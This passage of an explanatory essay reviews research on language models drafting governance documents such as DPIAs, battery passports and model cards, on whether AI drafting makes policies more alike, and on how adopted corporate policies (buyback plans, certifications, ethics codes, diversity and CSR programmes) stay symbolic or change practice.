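- 329 files (82.2%) were valid JSON, a common format for structured data.
- 253 files (63.2%) also matched the standard's schema, which specifies the parts a file may have and how they fit together.
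- 13 files (3.2%) passed the complete validator, which also looks for such things as inconsistent elements and duplicate identifiers.

Nine of the 13 came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four from Llama. Longer instructions led to fewer files that matched the schema. With only the text of the regulation added, 98% matched, but with the longest prompt, which included the full template and annotated rules, only 5% did. The models may have made more mistakes because their files included more of the template's elaborate structure, but the experiment did not test this.

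A file that fails validation may still contain the right figures for the battery, but another company's software may be unable to use it. A person reading the file would see all ten fields and probably think it was finished.

There was no technical validator for the DPIAs. Bücheler and colleagues combined two published DPIA templates into a list of fields, marked which ones the law requires, and recorded which fields each document contained. They also measured how consistently the same fields appeared when a model answered the same prompt 20 times. A consistency score of 1 means every field appeared every time.

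| What the DPIA prompt added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the model chose the sections | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| The wording of the law | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| A plain summary of the law's four requirements | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| A list of 21 required items | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

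Quoting the law made little difference. The list of 21 items made four of the five models more consistent, and most models' documents also became more complete with more guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Ministral included the most required fields, but their documents varied much more from one run to the next than Qwen's did.

Every model always listed the risks, the kinds of data, the groups of people affected and the technical safeguards, but on average the models described compliance mechanisms less than half the time. Some also left out the residual risk (the risk that remains after the safeguards), how long the organisation keeps the data, or who controls and processes it. Several of the omitted items concern how a particular organisation operates, whereas a model can list typical privacy risks from general knowledge.

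The scores call for some caution because they measure whether a section is present, not whether it is true or sensible. The cases were invented, so there was no real organisation against which to check a safeguard. The study also has no comparison group of DPIAs written by people, who leave things out too.

All five models are well behind the best of late 2026, and three were small even for their time. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested automatic model cards, left out models with fewer than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) because they consistently failed to produce structured output in preliminary tests. A company could also run the validator itself and send the errors back to the model until the file passes. With a current model and that extra step, the pass rate would presumably be far above 3.2%, so the figure is better read as a warning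 about unchecked output than as an estimate of what AI can do. There should also be fewer omissions in the DPIAs, since a detailed list of questions already removed some of them.

### Automatic model cards

Model cards are a good test of AI drafting because much of what they should contain is already in research papers and the files published with a model. Many models have no card, often because their developers lack the time to write one.

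In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) built a tool that writes a model card from these sources. They tested it on 48 popular models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and used other language models to judge whether the cited files supported each section. The judges found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). Each of the other 22 had one to three faulty sections out of about 34.

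About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were claims that the sources did not support. In one case, the tool inferred a model's language specialisation from its name. Some of the remaining errors came from the developers' own files. For example, BLOOM's paper gives a vocabulary of 250,680 items, but the configuration file gives 250,880, so a card that cites both for the same number will contradict one of them.

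These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Toma and colleagues chose popular models whose existing cards were at least 1,000 words long, so the developers had probably documented them better than most. The judges saw only the files that each generated card cited, and no person checked their verdicts. When the researchers withheld one type of source at a time, removing the research papers changed the cards most, so cards would be hardest to generate for models without a paper.

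Toma and colleagues gave a second tool the easier job of moving the text of an existing card into a standard template, and told it not to add anything. Yet 147 of the 1,440 sections (10.2%) contained something that the original did not support. The additions were mostly vague and tended to occur in descriptive sections, such as intended users and ethical considerations. There the tool inferred roles or intentions that the developers had never stated, the same kind of error as the plausible job title described earlier.

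Zhang and colleagues found a similar division in a larger sample of 2,541 sets of documents about models and datasets. On average across the language models they tested, the generated cards covered more than 70% of the expected fields on explicit matters such as performance, but less than half of those on ethics and maintenance. Language models also produced most of the content of the reference cards, so these percentages measure agreement with what another model extracted from the sources. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to review.

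### Facts that someone has to supply

Better models will make fewer mistakes with the sources they receive, but they still cannot report a fact that those sources don't contain. The forty-person company that sells a scheduling tool to hospitals might ask a language model for an impact assessment and give it only the product brochure. The table shows some of what the assessment should contain.

| What the assessment should state | Where the answer is | What a model can write without it |
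|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | With the director, and perhaps not in writing | A job title that such companies usually have |
| What the company tested, and what failed | In test logs and bug reports | A description of the usual tests |
| Which uses the company has refused | In emails, or only in people's memories | A general promise to refuse harmful uses |
| How much risk remains, and who accepted it | Nowhere, until somebody decides | "Residual risk is low" |

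The right-hand column may even turn out to be true. The trouble is that a reader cannot tell a lucky guess from a report, and neither can the manager who signs the document without asking anyone. (Whether different models would make the same guesses is a separate question.)

Some of these facts are easy to supply. A model with access to the company's test logs can summarise them, perhaps more thoroughly than a busy manager would. Other facts are unwritten habits, such as one senior programmer looking over every change before it goes to a hospital, and a person has to tell the model about these.

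The last row of the table differs from the others because it records a decision to accept a risk, while the others record facts. A language model can estimate how often the tool might double-book an operating theatre and suggest that this is tolerable, but there is no acceptance to record until someone with the authority has agreed. A statement of acceptance drafted before then can easily take the place of the decision.

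### The case for AI drafting

In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, argue that these models can improve policymaking and are perhaps best at drafting at present. A model can write a fluent first draft, restructure an unclear text and rewrite the same content for different audiences. It can also search more material than a team could read.

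Their conditions are that people verify the output against original sources and that a named person is answerable for each decision the model contributed to. The organisation should disclose what it used the model for, in more detail where the model contributed to the substance than where it only improved the grammar. It should also remain able to do the work without the model.

Fourie and colleagues followed their own advice on disclosure. In a note at the end of their document, they state that a language model's tasks included collecting and synthesising sources, drafting a table and doing the final editing, and that they verified all factual claims and sources themselves. On the director-general's account, the South African officials also used ChatGPT for editing. The relevant difference between the two documents is in the checking and disclosure. Fourie and colleagues present an argument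 and do not test whether organisations that adopt their principles write better policies.

The argument is strongest for organisations that would otherwise have no document or an unread template. The software company could start by asking the people who build and support the tool a list of questions, like the 21 items in the DPIA experiment. It could then give the model their answers and the test logs, and instruct it to write "unknown" wherever these contain no answer. This would warn readers that information is missing, as a blank in a template used to. Toma and colleagues gave their generating tool a similar option, and it often marked sections as having insufficient information.

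Language models can also help with the checking. To compare old and new model cards, Toma and colleagues had a small model break each original card into separate statements, typically about 69, and found that the lists needed few corrections. A company could use a model to break up a draft policy in the same way, but the responsible employee would need to know the work well enough to confirm or strike out each statement.

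Drafting this way takes longer than asking for a finished policy, which removes part of the appeal of using a model. How much checking is worthwhile depends on the document. A battery passport consists mainly of measurements, so little is lost if software assembles it and a validator checks the format. An impact assessment is different, because people are supposed to learn something by writing it. The job-training charity in the study by Bromley and colleagues would probably not have found its new identity if it had been given a finished plan. Likewise, if the model has already named the person who can stop a release, a manager has no reason to ask the programmers. A manager who does ask three of them may get three different answers, and the company can then fix the problem before the next release.

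## Whether AI drafting makes governance documents more alike

Companies that fill in the same template will have similar policies. It is harder to predict how similar their policies would be if each company asked a language model to write one. A model can tailor a policy to what a company says about itself, and the same rule can be worded in many ways. But most companies would use one of a few models, and many would use similar prompts.

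AI models are likely to give similar answers for several reasons. Developers train them on much of the same public text, which presumably includes the NIST framework and policies based on it. A model writes by repeatedly estimating which words are likely to come next and picking among them, so it tends to use common phrases. Developers also fine-tune their models, training them further to give answers that score well with human raters or with software that imitates them.

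Automatic evaluators of writing seem to favour familiar ideas. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on essays about public debates. All six tended to give higher scores to essays whose main argument other writers had also made. Among essays by people, they did so in 59% to 75% of the debates, although the lowest figure could be due to chance. An argument may be common because it is good, so the scores are not necessarily wrong. Still, a developer who trained a model on these scores would reward it for making the usual argument.

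### The Artificial Hivemind study and its baseline

The best-known evidence that models converge comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using cosine similarity, the measure Manikonda and Outlaw applied to university policies.

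Each model's answers to the same request were very alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a self-help page, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text written by other models, but the researchers cannot confirm this because developers keep training details secret.

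Random pairs of answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the gap between those scores and 0.8 comes from the difference in subject, since a metaphor about time and a description of an iPhone case would have little in common whoever wrote them. Jiang and colleagues describe the lower figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a fairer comparison by pairing answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. One answer might compare time to a river, for example, and the other to a thief. The answers came from 43 of the models in the original project. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same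 request, in the same language and at about the same length.

A smaller effect remained. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in the original study, even at a setting meant to increase variety. The models also concentrated on one idea. Of 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models' answers may reflect a human habit. Only human answers to the same request could settle this. The researchers ran a small pilot to collect some, but did not use the results because they suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model.

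The researchers also tried five other prompts for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more varied on most measures. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Similarly, a company that asks for an "original" AI policy may get new wording more easily than different rules.

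### Choosing what to compare AI drafts with

How much AI drafting appears to increase similarity depends on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose twenty managers each ask a language model to write an AI policy from the same brief, and the policies have an average similarity of 0.80. Another twenty managers write policies from that brief without AI, and theirs have an average similarity of 0.70. Unrelated business texts score 0.25. The AI-written policies therefore score 0.55 higher than unrelated texts, but only 0.10 higher than policies written from the same brief without AI.

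effect of AI = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10

effect of the shared brief = 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45

Most of the 0.55 difference between the AI drafts and the unrelated texts would exist even if nobody had used AI, but someone who compared only those two groups might attribute all of it to AI.

The right baseline also depends on what the companies would have done without AI. If the twenty managers would all have filled in the same template, their policies might have had a similarity of 0.95, and AI drafting would have lowered it by 0.15. This may well be the more realistic comparison for small companies, since few of them would have written a policy from scratch.

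In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 390 requests in 13 languages. Volunteers had already written answers to these requests, usually about three for each. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. The measured gap of 0.093 is close to the invented 0.10. The models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque, one of the languages that the models handled worst.

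When Davey and colleagues compared answers from different people with repeated answers from a single model, the gap was wider, at 0.200. The single model's answers had an average similarity of 0.857. This comparison may be the more relevant one if most companies use ChatGPT, although each company would add some details of its own. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Cutting all the answers to the same maximum length hardly changed the single-model result, but the researchers did not repeat this check for the comparison between different models. All 23 models were ones that anyone can download, so ChatGPT was not among them.

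There is some evidence that convergence between models is increasing. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models pick the most important sentences in 120 web documents, then compared their choices with passages that readers had highlighted on the website of Glasp, the researchers' company. Readers and models all tend to pick sentences in similar places, so the researchers subtracted the overlap expected from position and length alone. In a typical document, where each reader or model picks 14 of 70 sentences, the remaining overlap works out to about 0.6 of a sentence for two readers, 0.8 for two models from 2024, and 2.5 for two models from 2026.

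Picking sentences is a different task from writing a policy. The human baseline is also unusual, because the readers highlighted for their own purposes while the models followed an instruction. Nakayashiki and Watanabe chose this deliberately, reasoning that instructions make people more alike too. For governance documents, though, people with instructions are the better comparison, because a manager who writes an AI policy usually has to satisfy a customer's questionnaire or a law.

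### Wording, provisions and obligations

So far "alike" has meant similar in wording or general meaning. Two policies can also contain similar provisions (the matters they regulate, such as data storage or approval of new tools) or impose similar obligations. The following clauses are invented.

| Company A | Company B | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff need the security officer's approval for any new AI tool" | "Nobody may adopt an AI tool until the security officer has agreed to it" | The wording, but hardly the obligation |
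| "The director may stop a release" | "Any programmer may stop a release" | Two words, and with them who has the power |
| "A person must review AI output before release", where a release is any change to the software | The same sentence, where a release is the new version that comes out each year | Only the definition, and so how often anyone checks |

To see that the second and third pairs impose different rules, someone has to work out who must do what, and when, because neither a count of shared phrases nor cosine similarity would show the difference.

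The best evidence on provisions comes from comments on proposed regulations. US federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite public comment before adopting it. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked five models for feedback on the proposals in 558 such proceedings and compared it with the public's comments. The models addressed 78–99% of a proposal's provisions and spread their comments evenly, while the human commenters addressed 46% and concentrated heavily on a few.

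Such broad coverage makes overlap unavoidable. If two models each address at least 78% of the provisions, at least 56% of the provisions must appear in both sets of comments (78 + 78 − 100), whereas two people who each care about a handful of provisions may have none in common. The same habit would give every company's policy a complete set of standard headings. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a checklist is supposed to cover everything, and the 46% partly reflects that many provisions bother nobody. But a reader could no longer tell from the policy which risks the company worries about most.

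The models' positions differed from people's too. GPT-5-mini's claims recommended modifying a proposal 85.9% of the time, compared with 43.8% for people's claims. Only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of people's. Asking a model to write as a labour union or an industry representative mainly produced more claims, without bringing them much closer to people's.

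Spangher and colleagues tested how models comment on rules rather than how they draft them, and a drafter has less reason than a commenter to oppose anything. They also measured how much models differ from people, which is not quite the same as how much models resemble one another. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. But every model, regardless of size, covered the provisions evenly, so a better model would not necessarily concentrate on fewer of them.

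Kim and colleagues compared the arguments in 1,039 short essays from 195 New York Times debates with those in essays by five models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models' essays recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers took that view, while others wrote about religious purification, advertising or the futility of trying to control life.

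Those percentages probably exaggerate the difference. The newspaper invited its contributors, and an editor planning a debate will presumably look for people who disagree. Twenty compliance managers would be less varied. Kim and colleagues also chose one representative argument for each model from several essays, which leaves out the model's less typical answers. When they asked for a varied set of essays instead, between 45% and 82% of each model's main arguments were unique. Yet a typical model's essays still contained only about half of the arguments people had made, and were more likely to miss the narrow, specific ones.

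Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what a company would do. They told the models about a particular human writer, including the writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. Without this information, 9.1% of the models' supporting arguments were unique among essays with the same main argument. The average rose to 18.4% when a model wrote for different people in turn, still well below the human writers' 41.0%. Facts about a company might help more, because a model told that the senior programmer checks every change can include a detail that no other company's policy would contain.

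The supporting arguments also differed in kind. On cybersecurity, a human writer recommended complex passwords and frequent software patching, while a model wrote about the "externalities" of security failures. If policies follow the same pattern, AI drafts would be most alike in their statements of principle, which can be general enough for any company to adopt.

### Letting the model write and letting it edit

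How people use a model also affects the result. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a language model. Of these, 27 used it to write much of the essay, and their essays formed a tight cluster, away from those of the group without AI. The other 28 wrote most of the text themselves, and many used the model only for information or advice. Their essays resembled those of the group without AI.

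This suggests that consulting a model is fairly harmless, but the participants chose how much to use it. People with little to say about money and happiness may have been more inclined to let it write for them, and their essays might have been similar anyway.

A second experiment avoids that problem by having students and models revise the same drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave three models the original drafts and the same feedback, then compared their revisions with the students'. The students made small changes in different directions, whereas the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. The models did this, to a lesser extent, even when told to correct only the grammar.

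One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. This changes the emphasis of an essay, but removing a "perhaps" or adding an "until" in a policy may change the rule, and a manager who asked only for better grammar is unlikely to look for that. A company therefore can't assume that its rules will stay the same after an AI edit just because a person wrote the first draft.

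### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare AI policies drafted by language models with policies that people wrote to the same brief. The nearest is probably *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), in which language models proposed rules for four dilemmas in AI governance, such as a collision involving a self-driving car, and voted on one another's proposals. Each group was either five copies of one model or ten different models. In the groups of copies, fairness was often the main theme of more than 70% of proposals, compared with roughly 40–60% in the mixed groups. But the study had no human participants, and the models could read and imitate earlier proposals. Hota and Jokinen also say they have not yet assessed whether the proposals differed in substance or only rephrased similar solutions.

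*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) covers a task closer to governance paperwork, in which four models and one person answered the questions on a form for documenting computer simulations. The models' answers had an average similarity of 0.586 with one another and 0.497 with the person's. Because only one person took part, we can't tell whether two people's answers would have been any more alike. The DPIA experiment by Bücheler and colleagues had no human drafts at all, and some of its models varied considerably in which sections they included from one run to the next.

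A better test would not be especially difficult to run. Researchers could write briefs for several invented companies with different needs, say a hospital supplier, a bank and a school, and randomly assign experienced policy writers to one of four methods:

- writing without AI or a template
- filling in a standard template
- asking a language model for a finished policy
- answering a model's questions about the company before it writes

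*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, a 2026 study of essays, already uses part of this design. It includes essays written by people, by AI and by people using AI, under three kinds of prompt. Researchers studying policies should supervise the people writing without AI, because of what happened to the pilot by Schaeffer and colleagues. They should also use several current models, since the result could depend on the model.

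Readers who did not know how each policy was written would then record its provisions and obligations, including who must act, when, and with what exceptions. Scoring wording, provisions and obligations separately would show which of them, if any, had become more alike.

Comparing policies across companies would be the most informative test. Two policies for the same hospital supplier should be fairly alike, and a policy for the bank should differ from them wherever the bank's needs differ. If the AI drafts for the bank and the hospital supplier are as alike as two drafts for the same company, the model has made little use of the brief. Present evidence suggests that AI drafts would overlap with one another more than human drafts do in the provisions they cover, but would share less wording than filled-in templates. It gives hardly any basis for predicting how alike their obligations would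 be.

It would be easier to collect real policies from before and after ChatGPT and check whether they have become more alike, but the result would be hard to interpret. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) made this kind of comparison using 44 years of papers from a large conference on human–computer interaction. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper rose slightly in 2021, before ChatGPT was available, and fell back in 2026, when AI use should have been at its highest. Boilerplate also distorted the count. A standard permission notice appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled from 2020 but in only 6% of those from 2019, so the most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from the notice. AI policies would be even harder to compare because few companies had one before ChatGPT, and many of the later ones draw on the same new laws and standards.

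## When adopted policies stay symbolic and when they change practice

To tell whether anyone follows a policy, researchers need records of conduct, because comparing policy texts does not show this. Preferably, these are records that somebody keeps for another reason, such as those of a company's share purchases, its factories' emissions or the make-up of its management. AI governance has few such records, but finance, environmental regulation and employment law have had them for decades.

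### Share buybacks that never happened

A company can return cash to its shareholders by buying back its own shares. It usually first announces a board-approved plan stating how many shares it may buy, but the plan doesn't oblige it to buy any. This makes buybacks a convenient test of decoupling, since the policy and the practice can both be measured in shares.

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized US companies. Between September 1986 and December 1990, when investors were pressing managers to be more accountable, these companies adopted 544 stock buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Over the five years after adopting a plan, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares available under it each year.

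Westphal and Zajac offer a political explanation. A chief executive who spends cash on buybacks can't spend it on acquisitions or perks, and may prefer to announce a plan and keep the money. To test this, they built an index of the chief executive's power over the board, combining the chief executive's length of service relative to the directors', the share of directors who had joined later, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their plans. So did companies that shared directors with others that hadn't carried out theirs, especially if the chief executive was powerful. Managers may have learned from one another that an announcement was enough.

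The individual effects are modest. A company whose chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average bought about 0.4 percentage points less of the available shares each year. Companies that shared directors with companies that had bought nothing, rather than with companies that had bought everything they announced, bought about 2 points less. Westphal and Zajac also inferred motives from company records rather than asking the executives. According to *Study* (2009), a Phys.org report on research by the finance professor David Ikenberry, companies sometimes announce plans they never intend to carry out, but such cases are rare and most plans have sound economic motives.

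In *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, a survey with responses from 218 firms that had bought back shares, managers reported that buying fewer shares than announced was common, but considered it unethical to do so deliberately.

Companies could benefit from announcing a plan even if they never carried it out. Westphal and Zajac found that 54% of companies' long-term incentive plans for chief executives, which were meant to tie pay to performance, never granted any shares. They had earlier found that the stock market reacted well to such plans whether or not the company used them.

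Until January 2004, US companies did not have to disclose their buyback purchases, so investors could not easily check on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission then began to require quarterly reports of how many shares a company had bought each month, the average price, and how many it could still buy. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, followed 365 programmes announced that year. After 20 months the companies had completed 80.3% of their planned purchases on average, compared with 62.6% in earlier studies.

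Part of that increase could come from better data, since the earlier researchers had to estimate purchases or rely on companies that volunteered their figures. But companies that volunteer figures probably have less to hide, which would make the true increase larger. Simkovic also had no comparison group of companies exempt from the new rule. The rule only required companies to publish what they had done, not to buy shares or write a better plan.

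### Certificates, codes of ethics and diversity programmes

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. A certificate shows that an auditor found a management system in place, but it doesn't certify any particular level of emissions. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that the quality of the system's implementation affected the environmental performance of certified facilities. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary of their results, certified firms that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems did not perform significantly differently from uncertified firms.

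The average effect of a certificate is hard to interpret when some certified factories use the system and others don't. Suppose half of them use it and cut their pollution by 10%, while the other half ignore it and cut nothing. A researcher who compares certified factories with uncertified ones will find a 5% reduction, which describes neither group. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell which kind of factory it is buying from.

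Research on codes of ethics has a similar problem. Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies in 2008. According to *Living up to your codes?*, 35% of the studies found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% found no significant one, and 14% had mixed results. A count like this gives a small survey the same weight as a large study of legal violations, so it can't settle whether codes work. Many of the studies also recorded only whether a company had a code, so a code copied from an industry association would count the same as one the company had spent a year discussing.

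*Living up to your codes?* tried to do better by using quality ratings for 337 large US companies from 2004 to 2012. The ratings covered both what the code said and what the company did to support it, such as training staff, monitoring compliance and reporting breaches. Companies with higher scores had a lower cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding the shares. The researchers suggest that neglect of implementation may explain why earlier studies disagreed. That is plausible, but the cost of equity reflects how risky investors think a company is, and the ratings drew on questionnaires and surveys. A company that describes its ethics programme well might get a high rating and reassure its investors without behaving any better.

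The evidence on diversity programmes is closer to conduct, because US employers of a certain size report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined these data for 708 private workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, with information on when each had adopted which measures. They compared three approaches:

- making someone responsible for diversity, for example through affirmative action plans, a diversity manager or a task force
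- reducing managers' bias through training and feedback
- reducing the isolation of women and minority staff through mentoring and networks

Making someone responsible for diversity produced the broadest increases in the share of women and Black men in management. Mentoring and networks had modest effects, and training and feedback had the weakest. Training, mentoring and networks also worked better at employers that had made someone responsible. According to Kalev, as reported in Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007), so many employers choose badly because people assume that the solution is to reverse the cause, so if managers are prejudiced, they train the managers. But training doesn't require anyone to show that anything changed.

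Employers chose their own measures, so some of the difference may reflect their commitment rather than the measures. Following the same workplaces over time controls for lasting differences between them, but not for changes such as the arrival of a new chief executive who appoints a diversity manager and would have promoted more women anyway.

Unused policies can also do harm. Kalev and Dobbin's *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders* tracked more than 800 firms over more than three decades and found that "paper" policies often had adverse effects. Task forces were very effective, as were recruitment and mentoring programmes that managers ran themselves, possibly because managers who have spent a year recruiting or mentoring people have some stake in those people's success.

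### How courts come to accept the form

The software company's hospital customer and stock market investors both reward a policy without checking whether it is used. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that courts can come to do the same. US civil rights law of the 1960s banned employment discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with measures employers could point to, such as equal opportunity policies and grievance procedures. These spread until people assumed that any law-abiding employer would have them.

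Judges share the same assumptions. In Edelman's account, they first mention such structures in their opinions, then treat them as relevant to whether the employer discriminated, and finally defer to them, inferring fair treatment from the existence of a procedure without asking whether it works. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations the law is supposed to regulate end up shaping what it requires. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed more than a thousand federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that deference had become more common.

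In two 1998 decisions, the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. A written policy with a complaints procedure helps an employer make that case, but an employee may have stayed silent because they knew the last person who complained had suffered for it.

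A procedure can also look correct but leave the important decisions unchanged. Westphal and Zajac mention a study by Edelman and colleagues of a small liberal arts college, where an affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements but preserved discretion over hiring and promotion.

Judges may have deferred to employers' grievance procedures more often between 1965 and 1999 because the procedures improved, so the increase does not prove that they were merely symbolic. Edelman's argument applies most clearly where a judge never asks how many people used the procedure and what happened to them. AI laws that call for "appropriate" or "reasonable" oversight could develop in the same way, because they also leave lawyers and consultants to work out what compliance requires.

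### How a symbolic policy can take hold

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through.

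Surveillance and threats affect a company at different times, so the results for the two are compatible. A threat gives the company a reason to sign something quickly, while regular inspection gives it a reason to keep working on the problem afterward. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can support ordinary enforcement but can't replace it. Their finding about poor compliers is discouraging because these are the companies whose promises a regulator would most like to trust.

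A symbolic policy can also change practice through the people hired to run it. Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting procedure largely for show. Even a ceremonial procedure needs staff who understand it, so the agency recruited them. The recruits believed in the procedure, and as their influence grew, they made it the way the agency actually worked. This is only one agency, and in another the recruits might have become cynical or left. Still, a survey taken at a single moment would miss this mechanism.

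Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) defend what they call aspirational talk. A company that announces ambitions beyond its present conduct may be describing what it is trying to become, and the announcement can help it get there. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, explain how this could work. Managers often make such promises when critics suspect that the company has neglected its policies. Once they have committed themselves publicly, they are "morally entrapped", because anyone can criticize them for breaking their word. On this view, decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, is often temporary, and punishing every instance of it might only teach companies to promise less.

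The buyback results fit poorly with the argument that promises entrap managers. If they did, a company that had left one plan idle should have been under more pressure to carry out the next. Westphal and Zajac found instead that companies that had adopted incentive plans without using them went on to carry out less of their buyback plans. A promise probably entraps managers only if somebody will hold them to it, which may explain the difference. Social and environmental promises attract campaigners who remember them, whereas investors in the 1980s had little information about share purchases and had already rewarded the announcement.

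### Faking it and muddling through

In a large company, a policy may go unused without anyone having chosen that outcome, although Westphal and Zajac treat it as the chief executive's choice. The best evidence on this is a study of 17 multinationals by Crilly and colleagues, who interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and unions, about corporate social responsibility (CSR). They matched the companies in pairs or threes within an industry so that each group faced similar pressures.

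All 17 companies had published ethical codes and reported on their social and environmental performance, at least in part, under the same international guidelines. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary commitment to responsible business. The one that hadn't, which Crilly and colleagues call Smart, was among the most thorough in putting its policies into practice. The researchers judged practice by evidence such as social targets in managers' appraisals and the influence of CSR on purchasing and investment.

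They considered four possible causes. To estimate how easily companies could hide their conduct, they compared outsiders' ratings of companies with those of a better-informed rating agency. They also measured how much the outsiders agreed on what companies owed society, and how much each company's managers agreed. For the fourth cause, the motive for CSR, they had executives divide ten points among four reasons, two about reducing risks and costs and two about finding new business. They then used software to find combinations of causes that consistently went with use or neglect.

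| Result | Outside the company | Inside the company | Examples (invented names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate evasion | Outsiders can't easily see what the company does | Managers want mainly to reduce risk, and disagree about the company's responsibilities | Consumption, Energetic, Miner |
| Muddling through | Outsiders disagree about what they want | Managers disagree too, and local units decide for themselves | Silicon, Technic, Scientific |
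| Use for business reasons | Outsiders can't easily see what the company does, so they are wary of it | Managers expect the policy to bring opportunities | Edible, Power |
| Use as a matter of routine | Outsiders disagree about what they want | Managers agree about the company's responsibilities | Smart, HighFinance, Nucleus |

The companies in the first row placed their CSR staff in communications or corporate relations. A Consumption executive said that the company had received reputation awards but needed to "change our internal behavior". At the companies in the second row, headquarters was often sincere about its policies. Technic's policies applied worldwide, but an environmental campaigner who had visited its factories in China found that even head office lacked information about conditions there. The middle managers who had to carry out the policies often had no training and were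 not included in discussions about them.

Edible and Consumption were both food companies that could have concealed neglect. Edible's managers saw this as a problem, because suppliers and communities that cannot tell good companies from bad ones are reluctant to work with either. The managers therefore had a reason to let outsiders see more.

The explanation is incomplete. Two mining companies, Excavation and Resource, received identical scores on all four causes, yet Excavation carried out its policies and Resource did not. A bank, Capital, had the conditions for using its policies but a mediocre record. It had adopted them only in 2004, shortly before the interviews, and later ratings suggested it was improving, so an inspector in 2005 might easily have mistaken a slow start for neglect.

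This distinction affects how to close the gap between policy and practice. Tougher inspection should work at Miner, because its managers knew what they weren't doing. Technic needed someone to train the factory managers and ask them what was happening.

### What the working policies had in common

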